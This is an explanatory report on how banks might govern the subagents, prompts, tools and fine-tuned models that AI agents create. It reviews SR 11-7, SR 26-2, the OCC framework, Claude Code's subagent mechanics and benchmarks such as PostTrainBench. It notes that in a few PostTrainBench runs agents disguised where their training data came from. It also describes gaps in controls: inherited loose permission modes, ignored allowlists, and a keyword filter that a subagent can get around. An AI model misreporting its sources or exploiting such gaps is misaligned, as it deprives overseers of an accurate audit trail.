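# Governing the models, prompts, tools and subagents that AI agents create

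## How banks govern their models, and why AI agents fall outside the rules

An AI agent is an AI model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools (programs and services the model can call), so that it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. As they work, agents can now start other agents, called subagents, and write the prompts (written instructions) that direct them. They can also write programs to use as new tools, and fine-tune models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which produces a new model by changing the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An agent-made component is any subagent, prompt, tool or fine-tuned model that an agent creates. Often no person looks at these components before they go into use, and organisations that run agents have to decide how much that matters and what to do about it.

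Banks have faced an earlier version of this problem. They use many models to score loan applicants, detect fraud and estimate losses, and they have developed practices for listing, testing, approving and monitoring those models, known as model risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, traces the history to 1997 in *Model Risk Management* (2026). That year it issued guidance for examining credit scoring models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models in general, which most bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7 (the OCC's number is 2011-12). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that does not cover AI agents.

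Such rules are hard to apply to agents. Suppose a loan officer asks an agent to improve a credit report, the document a lending committee reads about a corporate borrower before deciding on a loan. The agent starts twenty subagents and writes each one a prompt to look into a different part of the borrower's business. The borrower's accounts are in an odd format, so the agent writes a parser, a program that extracts the figures. It then fine-tunes a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to flag footnotes that may indicate hidden debt. The report is ready in an hour, and the loan officer has seen none of the 42 components the agent made. It is unclear which of them count as "models" that somebody at the bank has to list, test and approve.

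### The practices in the 2011 guidance

In SR 11-7, the regulators defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, including expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative.

Under this definition, the classifier in the credit case is a model, since it turns the text of a footnote into a probability. The parser is not, because it copies figures from one format to another without estimating anything. The subagents are harder to classify. One that forecasts the borrower's cash flow produces a quantitative estimate and one that summarises pending lawsuits does not, although both may run on the same underlying AI model and differ only in their prompts. A prompt on its own is not a model, even if it contains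 the forecast's assumptions.

The first practice for anything that did count as a model was to list it in an inventory, with its owner, purpose, status and risk level. Under SR 11-7 the inventory covered models that were in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry was to include the model's inputs (other models among them), any restrictions on its use, who was responsible for developing and validating it, and how long the bank expected it to stay valid. A variant that warranted its own validation got its own entry. An inventory like this works if there is a responsible person to name and the model lasts long enough to be recorded. In the credit case the bank can name the loan officer, who did not choose the classifier's training data and may not know that the classifier exists. The subagents finish before anyone could record even one of them.

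Provenance is the record of what a component was made from, who or what made it, and how. SR 11-7 had no separate chapter on provenance, but its guidance on documentation covered much of it. Banks were expected to record data sources, assumptions and design choices in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow how it works. A human developer who has documented a model badly can usually still answer questions about it, but a subagent that picked a data source may no longer be running when someone asks about that choice. The bank may then have to reconstruct whatever it did not record at the time.

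The next step was independent validation, which is testing by competent people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval. Validators judged whether the design suited the purpose, checked that the model kept working as intended, and compared its estimates with what later happened. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. A yearly review suits a credit scoring model that stays in use for a long time and scores thousands of applicants, some of whom default. The agent's classifier may read one set of accounts and never run again, so it leaves no track record. The only outcome that bears on its quality is whether this borrower repays, which could take years to find out.

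In the letter that introduced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. The term means critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the letter, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. For incentives, the guidance favoured challengers who were separate from the developers and supported by suitable pay and culture. Competence meant enough technical skill to criticise the model properly, and influence meant enough authority, standing and senior management support for criticism to lead to action.

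Competence and influence carry over to agents fairly easily, at least on paper, because somebody has to understand the component and somebody has to be able to stop it. The thinking about incentives is tied much more closely to human builders, who may have bonuses and reputations that depend on their models. An agent gets no bonus, and whatever inclines it to pass its own work comes from its training and instructions, which a bank's pay policy doesn't affect.

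Approval is a recorded decision, by someone with authority to refuse, that a component may be used for a stated purpose. Under SR 11-7, the business unit that owned a model had to ensure it was validated and approved before use, and control staff were to have the authority to restrict the model. The stated purpose matters because a sound model can do harm in the wrong setting. For example, a classifier that works on manufacturers' footnotes may fail on those of insurers. Approval also requires a delay between building a component and using it, long enough for a person to refuse. In the credit case, there is no such delay unless someone designs one into the system.

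Change control and monitoring then kept the running model the same as the approved one. SR 11-7 called for procedures that let only approved parties alter a model's code and logged every change for auditors to inspect. Models with material changes went back to validation. *Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the "London Whale" affair as an example of the kind of change banks fear. Traders at JPMorgan modified a model of possible losses, and the reported risk went down. Change control catches such changes by comparing a new version with a stable old one. An agent that writes twenty new prompts for every report has no stable old version to compare them with. A bank could treat each prompt as a change, or treat none of them as a change because the agent's own code stayed the same, but neither choice would help a reviewer much.

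A fair objection is that banks already govern models whose builders they cannot question, because they buy many of their models from vendors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology. The bank is still supposed to understand the design as best it can, validate the product and monitor its performance. These practices can therefore survive without an in-house builder, though having one helps. But a vendor is a company with a contract, and its product usually stays recognisable from one month to the next. Vendor models therefore show that banks can cope with an opaque builder, but are much weaker evidence that they can cope with components that exist for an hour.

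### The replacement of April 2026

The new guidance, SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, keeps most of this vocabulary and loosens nearly everything else. A model must still produce quantitative estimates from input data, and it must draw on statistical, economic or financial theory to do so. The definition now also requires a model to be "complex", and it no longer mentions "techniques" or "assumptions". The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

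The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it has unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or if it does business beyond ordinary community banking. The guidance is not binding, even on large banks. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

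SR 11-7 was also guidance, but its wording was firmer. The regulators wrote in 2011 that banks "should" maintain an inventory, while the 2026 guidance describes doing so as "common industry practice". The new guidance also drops the yearly review and bases the timing of validation on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Validation still generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, provided the bank attends more closely to the model's limitations, tells the people affected about them and considers controls such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. This is one of the more useful passages for governing agents, because it covers cases where use cannot wait for testing. However, the agencies present such cases as exceptions, and with agents they would be the norm.

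Banks may also sort their models by materiality, which combines how much business depends on a model with how important its purpose is. A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

A footnote to the definition excludes AI agents. In it, the agencies write that generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so are outside the scope of the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. They also confirm that the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

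Of the 42 components in the credit case, at most one, the classifier, is within scope. The twenty subagents are excluded because they are agentic AI, and their prompts are excluded because they are part of how the subagents run. The parser is deterministic software, which the definition excludes even without the footnote. If the classifier is a conventional statistical model that reads a footnote and returns a probability, it is a non-generative, non-agentic AI model and is within scope, whether a person or an agent built it. If the agent made the classifier by fine-tuning a small language model to output only a yes or a no, the bank could argue either way, because the language model is generative by design but the classifier's output is restricted to two answers.

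So the bank may not know it has the component that most clearly calls for listing and validation, and the agent that could report it is outside the guidance. A bank that takes SR 26-2 seriously for its ordinary models therefore has a reason to track what its agents build, despite the footnote's exclusion.

The guidance also covers aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on each other or share data, methods or assumptions. This would fit the subagents well if they were in scope. Twenty subagents that run on the same AI model are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent answers.

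### US supervisors and agents since April

The exclusion's practical effect depends on what banks were doing before it. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, banks had largely managed AI as an operational risk under two frameworks, model risk management and third-party risk management (which covers outside suppliers). Many banks, then, had been extending the 2011 practices to generative AI without waiting for confirmation that the definition fitted. The footnote removed the official text behind their use of model risk management for this purpose.

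Commentators disagree about how to read this exclusion. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing expectations about risk still apply. The footnote supports that reading, but a bank can hardly fail to meet an expectation that it use its own judgement. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* puts more emphasis on how much bankers now have to work out for themselves, especially about agentic AI. Both seem right, since banks must still manage the risk but the agencies have withdrawn their description of how to do it.

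In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It appears not to have been published by early December, so its questions are unknown beyond the OCC's one-sentence description.

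*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, relying on unnamed sources, that three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that a group of attorneys general has also pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

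The most substantial federal step came on 4 November, when the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law had until then called artificial intelligence. Despite its title, the framework deals with ordinary bank uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, and it mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC drafted it with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

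Under this framework, examiners may classify risk by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the agent and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This departs from SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes rule-based software.

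The OCC's framework also reuses much of the older vocabulary. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is for, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it can reach and which actions it can take. It may do this before deployment and again after a material change. Its inventory may link those limits to ownership and provenance, and its governance may include a complete inventory and approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates". The firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks.

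It also takes the use case as its main unit. For the credit agent, that probably means one assessment of "an agent that improves credit reports", covering its purpose, permissions and owner. The bank would have to work out for itself whether the agent's decision to fine-tune a classifier is a material change that calls for a fresh assessment.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators draw the boundary differently, and CRA describe the international approaches as increasingly divergent. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model resembles the American one of 2011 but allows the output to be qualitative. The subagent that summarises lawsuits therefore fits this definition better than it fitted the American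 one. SS1/23 has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI. It also calls for a senior manager to take responsibility for the bank's whole model risk framework, so supervisors can hold someone to account even when nobody can say who built a component.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, whereas the American agencies treated the speed of AI development as a reason to wait.

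In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which would cover technologies including generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The guidelines would cover the credit agent whether or not its output counts as a quantitative estimate.

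## How agents create subagents, prompts, tools and models

Whichever regulator's definition applies, a bank must be able to find an agent-made component before it can list or test it. Whether the bank can find it depends on how the agent makes the component, what the component inherits from its creator, how long it lasts and what record remains afterwards. Much of this depends on the harness, the software that runs an agent's loop, passes on its tool calls and enforces permissions. A harness can keep records even if the agent keeps none.

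### Subagents

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, for example, explains in unusual detail the rules for subagents in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The agent that starts a subagent, called its parent agent, does so by calling a tool named "Agent" and passing it a prompt describing the task. The harness then starts the subagent as a separate instance with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. By default, the subagent works in the background while the parent carries on.

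People can define types of subagent for Claude Code beforehand. A definition is a text file with a name, a description of when to use the subagent and standing instructions, and it may also set the tools, model and permissions. Claude Code comes with a general-purpose type, so writing a definition is optional. The agent can also write definitions itself. If a user asks for a code reviewer, Claude writes the file, and Claude Code usually makes the new type available for the next task within seconds. Anthropic tells users to open the file and check it, but Claude Code loads it whether or not they do.

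According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the only content a parent agent passes to a subagent is the prompt. The subagent doesn't receive the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions, though it normally loads the project's instruction files, which Claude Code reads at the start of a session. If the loan officer in the credit case mentions early on that the borrower's property arm is being sold and should be left out, the twenty subagents will receive that information only if the agent repeats it in each of their prompts. Even when a user picks a subagent by name, Claude writes the prompt it receives.

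The exception is a fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far, together with the parent's instructions, tools and model. Claude can now start forks on its own by default. A fork is less likely to miss something the user said earlier, but it carries over any mistake the parent has made.

By default, a subagent gets every tool available to subagents, but its definition can list fewer. The harness withholds a few tools, including the one for asking the user a question, from all subagents except forks. A subagent that isn't a fork therefore has to guess or ask another agent when its instructions are unclear.

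Claude Code's permission modes determine how often a person must approve an action. In the default mode, Claude Code asks for approval. Other modes accept file edits automatically, use a classifier to review commands, or skip permission prompts. A subagent's definition can specify a mode, but if the main conversation is in one of those three looser modes, Claude Code ignores that setting and runs the subagent in the main conversation's mode. For example, a bank might define a subagent that queries the loan database and require it to ask before each step. If an employee has turned off permission prompts in the main session, the subagent will run those queries without asking.

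When the main conversation is in the default mode, a definition can give its subagent a looser permission mode, such as accepting edits, but it can't make the subagent skip permission prompts. The list of tools is a firmer limit than the permission mode, because a subagent can't edit files in any mode if its definition leaves out the tools for doing so.

A subagent also runs on the same model as the agent that started it, unless its definition, the parent agent or a setting specifies another. The credit agent's twenty subagents would therefore all share its model by default.

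Until June 2026, subagents in Claude Code could not start other subagents. They now can, up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic also limits the number running at once to 20, which is just enough for the credit agent's twenty. While 20 are running, the harness blocks new ones. There is no limit on the total over a session, so an agent can use hundreds in batches. Users can change both limits, and a high-effort setting called ultracode removes the limit of 20.

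Some controls work on a main agent but not on its subagents. An organisation can restrict a main agent to certain types of subagent by listing them in the agent's definition, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition. An organisation that relies on the list to keep out unapproved types would also have to turn off nesting or block those types in the settings.

When a subagent finishes, only its final message goes back to its parent, which may summarise it again. A finding from the third layer can pass through three more summaries before it reaches the user, and each agent along the way can drop an important caveat. The harness adds a header to the message stating that any approval claimed inside it carries no authority from the user, but this doesn't restore information that the summaries left out.

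Claude Code stores a full transcript of each subagent in a separate file, including its tool calls, their results and its reasoning, and deletes it after 30 days by default. Anthropic also attaches an identifier to each subagent's messages for the tool call that started it, so software that collects the messages can work out which agent started which. An organisation can also keep its own log by running a script whenever a subagent starts or ends. It has to set this up itself, and should probably do so early, because a bank may want to examine a credit report years after the transcripts are deleted.

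Definitions can disappear sooner than transcripts. A user or script can pass definitions to Claude Code at launch. Claude Code keeps these definitions only for that session and never saves them to disk, so a later reviewer has no definition file to read.

Claude can resume many finished subagents with their full history for as long as their transcripts last. A reviewer could therefore ask a subagent why it chose a particular data source, which reduces the problem of reviewing work after the agent that built it has finished. However, the answer would be new text from a model that has just reread its old transcript, so a reviewer should trust the transcript more. Claude cannot resume the built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning, so reviewers can't question them this way.

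Other products leave more of the design to the model. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a mode called agent swarm, in which one agent could direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on a single task. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts, to train the directing agent in when to split a task, what subagents to create and what to give each of them. Nobody defines the roles beforehand. Claude also delegates on its own judgement, but Claude Code users can read any subagent definitions they have written. Whatever governs a swarm's division of labour is in the model's weights, where users can't read it.

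### Prompts

Most prompts that a parent agent writes for a subagent are used once and then kept only in a transcript. Agents also create prompts that stay in use, either by running an automatic optimiser or by leaving notes for later sessions.

*GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) describes a well-known prompt optimiser of the same name. Suppose a bank uses a prompt that asks a language model to mark whether footnotes hide debt, and has several hundred old footnotes that its analysts have already marked. GEPA sets some of these footnotes aside for scoring and tries the prompt on a few of the others. It collects the model's reasoning, its answers and any feedback, such as an analyst's comment on a mistake. A language model then reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt, which might add that a guarantee to an affiliate counts as debt even when the accounts give no amount.

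GEPA tests the revised prompt on the same few footnotes and discards it if it does no better than the old one. Otherwise, GEPA scores the new prompt on the footnotes it set aside and adds the prompt to a pool of candidates. Then it picks a candidate from the pool and starts again.

GEPA differs from simple trial and error in how it chooses which prompt to revise. It chooses among the prompts that have the top score on at least one of the footnotes it set aside, and favours those that lead on more of them. Always revising the prompt with the best average score could leave an optimiser stuck refining one approach. Under GEPA's rule, a prompt that is mediocre overall but is the only one to catch a certain kind of lease remains a candidate, and later prompts can build on its insight. GEPA can also merge two candidates. When it has used up its allotted trial runs, it returns the prompt with the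 best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA, which rewrites a system's instructions, outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights, by up to 20% on their tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Rewriting instructions can therefore change a system's behaviour as much as retraining does. A bank that sends a retrained classifier to its validators but treats an optimised prompt as a mere setting would be choosing what to review on grounds that have little to do with how much the output changes.

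Optimisers keep fairly good records because they need them to work. While GEPA runs, it stores every candidate in the pool, the prompt each one came from and their scores. The bank will still have these records a month later only if someone saved the run. The winning prompt on its own contains the instructions, but doesn't show which footnotes led to them or how many alternatives failed.

In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can give it a memory directory that persists between sessions. Each time the subagent starts, the harness copies the beginning of its main memory file into its prompt, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. If the file is longer than that, the harness also adds an instruction to tidy it. The subagent therefore writes part of its own future prompt and decides what to delete from it. A note that one borrower reports leases under an odd heading will improve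 the next credit report, but if the subagent wrongly notes that pension footnotes are safe to skip, it will repeat the mistake in every report until somebody reads the file and corrects it.

A bank's ability to trace such a note depends on where the file is. Anthropic recommends keeping it with the project, where a team can put it under version control (software that stores every past version of a file). Memory can also be kept in a user's home directory, where it applies to all of that person's projects, or in a local folder that the team leaves out of version control. In those cases, only the latest text remains once the transcripts are gone, unless someone keeps a backup. Turning memory on also switches on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so a subagent meant to be read-only may be able to change files.

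The project's instruction files affect more agents than any one subagent's memory does, because they load into the main conversation and into most subagents. Claude Code doesn't let a message from another agent change these files or a subagent's permissions. But an agent with permission to edit the project's files can generally edit the instruction files too, and any line it adds would load into most subagents started in the project afterwards.

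### Tools and skills

The simplest tool an agent can make is a program like the parser in the credit case. The agent writes the code to a file, runs it, reads the error message and tries again until the output looks right. The program lasts until someone deletes the file. It generally runs with the same access as the agent's command line, so a parser meant for one set of accounts may be able to open every other file the agent can.

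A program can also hide an action from a check that would otherwise catch it. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent restricted to reading a database, where a script blocks any command that contains words such as "INSERT" or "DELETE". But the script checks only the text of the command, so the subagent could run an existing program that deletes records without using any of those words. A database account without permission to delete would be a better barrier.

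Agents have been saving their programs for reuse since at least 2023. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, for example to mine iron or fight a zombie. After each attempt, GPT-4 revised the program using error messages and a description of what had happened in the game. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked. If it had, Voyager stored it in a library with a description of what it did, and retrieved it for similar tasks. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the library grew more capable without changes to GPT-4's weights. Wang and colleagues also showed that the library helped in a new Minecraft world.

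The present-day equivalent is the skill, a saved package of instructions and code that an agent uses much like a tool. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can load particular skills at the start, but the subagent can also find and use the project's other skills unless someone removes the tool for doing so. Subagents can therefore use a skill that another agent saved in a shared folder, even if nobody assigned it to them. If someone later deletes or disables a skill that a definition loads at the start, Claude Code runs the subagent without it and notes this only in a debugging log, so the user may never notice.

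It is less clear that agents benefit from skills they write themselves. *SkillsBench* (Li et al., 2026) tested this with 86 tasks from 11 fields. Agents attempted each task with no skill, with a skill prepared by people, or with one the model had written for itself before starting. The skills prepared by people raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, while the self-written ones made no difference on average.

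Alzubi and colleagues got a better result in *EvoSkill* (2026). Their system examines an agent's failures, writes or edits a skill in response, and keeps the change only if it improves performance on questions that the system has set aside. Accuracy rose from about 61% to 68% on questions about US Treasury documents and from about 27% to 39% on difficult search questions, with no change to the underlying model.

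The main difference is probably testing. In *SkillsBench* the model wrote skills and used them untested, whereas EvoSkill discarded skills that did not help, as Voyager had done more crudely. Models have improved since early 2026 and may now write better skills at the first attempt. But an organisation that lets agents save whatever they like will get a folder of untested skills, and these results give little reason to think that such a folder improves the agents.

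### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model takes an agent more work to create than a subagent, prompt or tool. The agent has to find or generate training data, put it into the right format, write a training script, run it on suitable hardware, test the result and save the new weights. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best public measure of how well agents do this. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues a text, into a useful assistant.

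Rank and colleagues give an agent a small base model and one test on which to improve it, along with internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI. They supply no training data, starter code or settings. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The seven tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (producing correct calls to software tools). The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that fails gets the base model's score.

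In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to write Python functions, which the base model could not do in the test's format. The agent searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions. Its first training attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. The saved model would not load until the agent downloaded a missing file, and it then scored 28.7%. With less than an hour left, the agent trained once more on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude Opus 4.5 usage.

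Renting the chip for ten hours costs $30. A new model costs around $35, which is too little to stop an agent from making one for a single credit report.

The overall score is a weighted average. For each test *i*, the weight is proportional to

1 / (official score*ᵢ* − base score*ᵢ*)

where the official score is that of the version post-trained by the model's own developer. Tests on which developers gain little therefore count for more. For instance, official post-training adds 27.5 points in competition mathematics and 83.5 in function calling, so a point gained by an agent in mathematics is worth about three times as much.

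In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. The 23.2% somewhat overstates what the agent achieved, because the base models reached 18.1% without training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' improvement came from teaching models to answer in the required format.

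Later agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% and one running Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version, while the best agent in March closed about 36%. The comparison is rough because the March figure averages over all four base models, but the difference in base models is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

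The averages combine very different scores on individual tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B scored 93.5% in function calling, compared with 84% for the official version, but only 13.6% in creative writing, compared with 49.2%. An agent running Kimi K3 beat the official version at health advice but scored zero in function calling. In the March results, scores also varied widely between repeated runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% in function calling, with a standard deviation of about 41 points across runs.

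Agents have therefore been strongest where the goal is narrow and easy to measure. Even in March, one had raised Gemma-3-4B's function-calling score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues rightly point out that Google was building a general assistant and the agent was not, but an agent in a bank will not usually be building one either. The footnote classifier in the credit case, for example, has one narrow job, and an agent can measure its own success if the bank has labelled examples.

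A fine-tuned model inherits most of its knowledge from its base model, along with the base model's flaws. It also picks up the habits and errors in its training data, and if another model generated that data, it inherits from that model too. Agents almost always began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only Claude models went on to use reinforcement learning, and most of them did so rarely. Some agents preferred to retrain all the weights. Others used LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The result can be a small file that does nothing until somebody loads it with the base model, so a search for complete models could miss it.

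Most run folders held several numbered versions of the training script, up to ten in some cases, and the scripts showed which data the agent had loaded. This evidence was available because the agents tended to save successive versions and the researchers kept everything. The model weights don't list the data used to train them, and in a few runs the agent disguised where its data came from.

Developers are building harnesses specifically for automating post-training, and some of these would leave a better record of what the agent did. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several. DataMaster, by Du and colleagues, arranges an agent's attempts at preparing data in a tree and stores reusable evidence from them. AutoTrainess, by Yu and colleagues, makes planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging into explicit steps the agent must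 work through. RSI-Dojo instead generates many post-training tasks and uses agents' attempts at them to train the ability into a model's weights. An agent trained this way might need less of a harness, which could mean fewer records.

### Agents in the development of large models

PostTrainBench uses small models and a single chip. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how agents are speeding up research inside a leading AI company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated how many of the research tasks given to its agents were completed without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

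OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so the improvement may come partly from better agents and partly from people learning which tasks to hand over. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed in 75% of those involving complex code for running finished models.

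The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Udinmwen put the highest spending at about $23,000. The Rundown AI reported that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. That is more than 45 hours of agent activity a day, so no researcher can follow all of it. Running time doesn't measure quality, though, and researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained of poor judgement and "AI slop".

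People at OpenAI who discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still credited them to humans. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic has reported a similar shift. In February Claude led less than 1% of the company's work on AI research and development, and by August that share had risen to 26%. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

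For a bank, this extends the question beyond what its own agents make. Agents increasingly help build the general-purpose models it rents from vendors, and the bank has no access to those agents' transcripts. It would have to ask the vendor for them, and the vendor may not have kept them.

### The four kinds compared

The table uses Claude Code's defaults for subagents, memory and skills. Other products differ in the details, and an organisation can keep much fuller records.

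| Component | How long it lasts | What it inherits | What record exists by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Until its task ends, though Claude can resume most subagents while the transcript exists | The parent's prompt, the project's instruction files, all tools available to subagents unless its definition lists fewer, usually the parent's model and sometimes its permission mode | A full transcript for 30 days; no saved definition if someone supplied it for one session only |
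| Prompt | One use for a task prompt; until someone replaces it for an optimised prompt or memory file | Whatever the parent chose to include, or the wording and lessons of earlier versions | The task prompt in the transcript; the current text of a lasting prompt, with older versions only if someone saved them |
| Tool or skill | Until someone deletes the file | The access of whichever agent runs it | The code and instructions; the reasons for them only in the transcript |
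| Fine-tuned model | Until someone deletes the weights | The base model's knowledge and flaws, and the habits and errors of its training data | The weights and any scripts the agent leaves behind; no automatic list of the training data |

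## The view that every component should be listed, tested and approved

A bank could respond to such uneven records by extending model risk management to everything an agent makes. It would list every subagent, prompt, tool and fine-tuned model, test each one independently and approve it before use, even though the April 2026 guidance excludes most of them.

Supporters differ on the details. PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), a consultancy's proposal, suggests that each validated agent "may require its own model ID and version in the registry", with another ID for the system the agents form together. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a vendor's handbook, argues that agents need no new kind of governance and fit into banks' existing practices. The most detailed proposal is *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto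 and colleagues, 2026). Senior model risk staff at HSBC, US Bank, Truist and several other banks reviewed earlier drafts, which shows that banks are interested but not that any of them has adopted it.

A complete inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the credit report fails to mention that the borrower has guaranteed an affiliate's loans, and the bank lends too much. Somebody has to find out which of the 42 components missed the guarantee, withdraw it and check any other reports that relied on it. If the classifier has an entry with an owner and a list of uses, this work might take an afternoon. Otherwise the investigator depends on transcripts, which the harness may have deleted after 30 days. A named owner also has a reason to ask questions about a component before it causes a problem.

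Financial firms seem to need help with ownership. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms had a person accountable for AI, but most split accountability three or more ways. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA was still finding unclear accountability in October 2026, along with weak oversight and gaps in monitoring.

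Supporters also argue that banks have lost money on unlisted models, but well-documented cases are hard to find. That may be partly because a bank that never listed a model would struggle to notice the losses it caused. In the London Whale affair, JPMorgan knew about the model and the trouble came from a change to it, so the case supports change control more than listing.

The argument from scale has better support. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that some banks manage only 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. About a fifth of commercial banks use more than 1,000 models, according to a survey in Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. But a quarter of the banks in *2025 EMEA Model Risk Management* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, listed less than 75%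 of their models. Banks built up their inventories over years, whereas the credit agent makes 42 components in an hour. After 120 reports it would have made 5,040, more than the largest inventory in Risk.net's study.

### Szpruch and colleagues' framework

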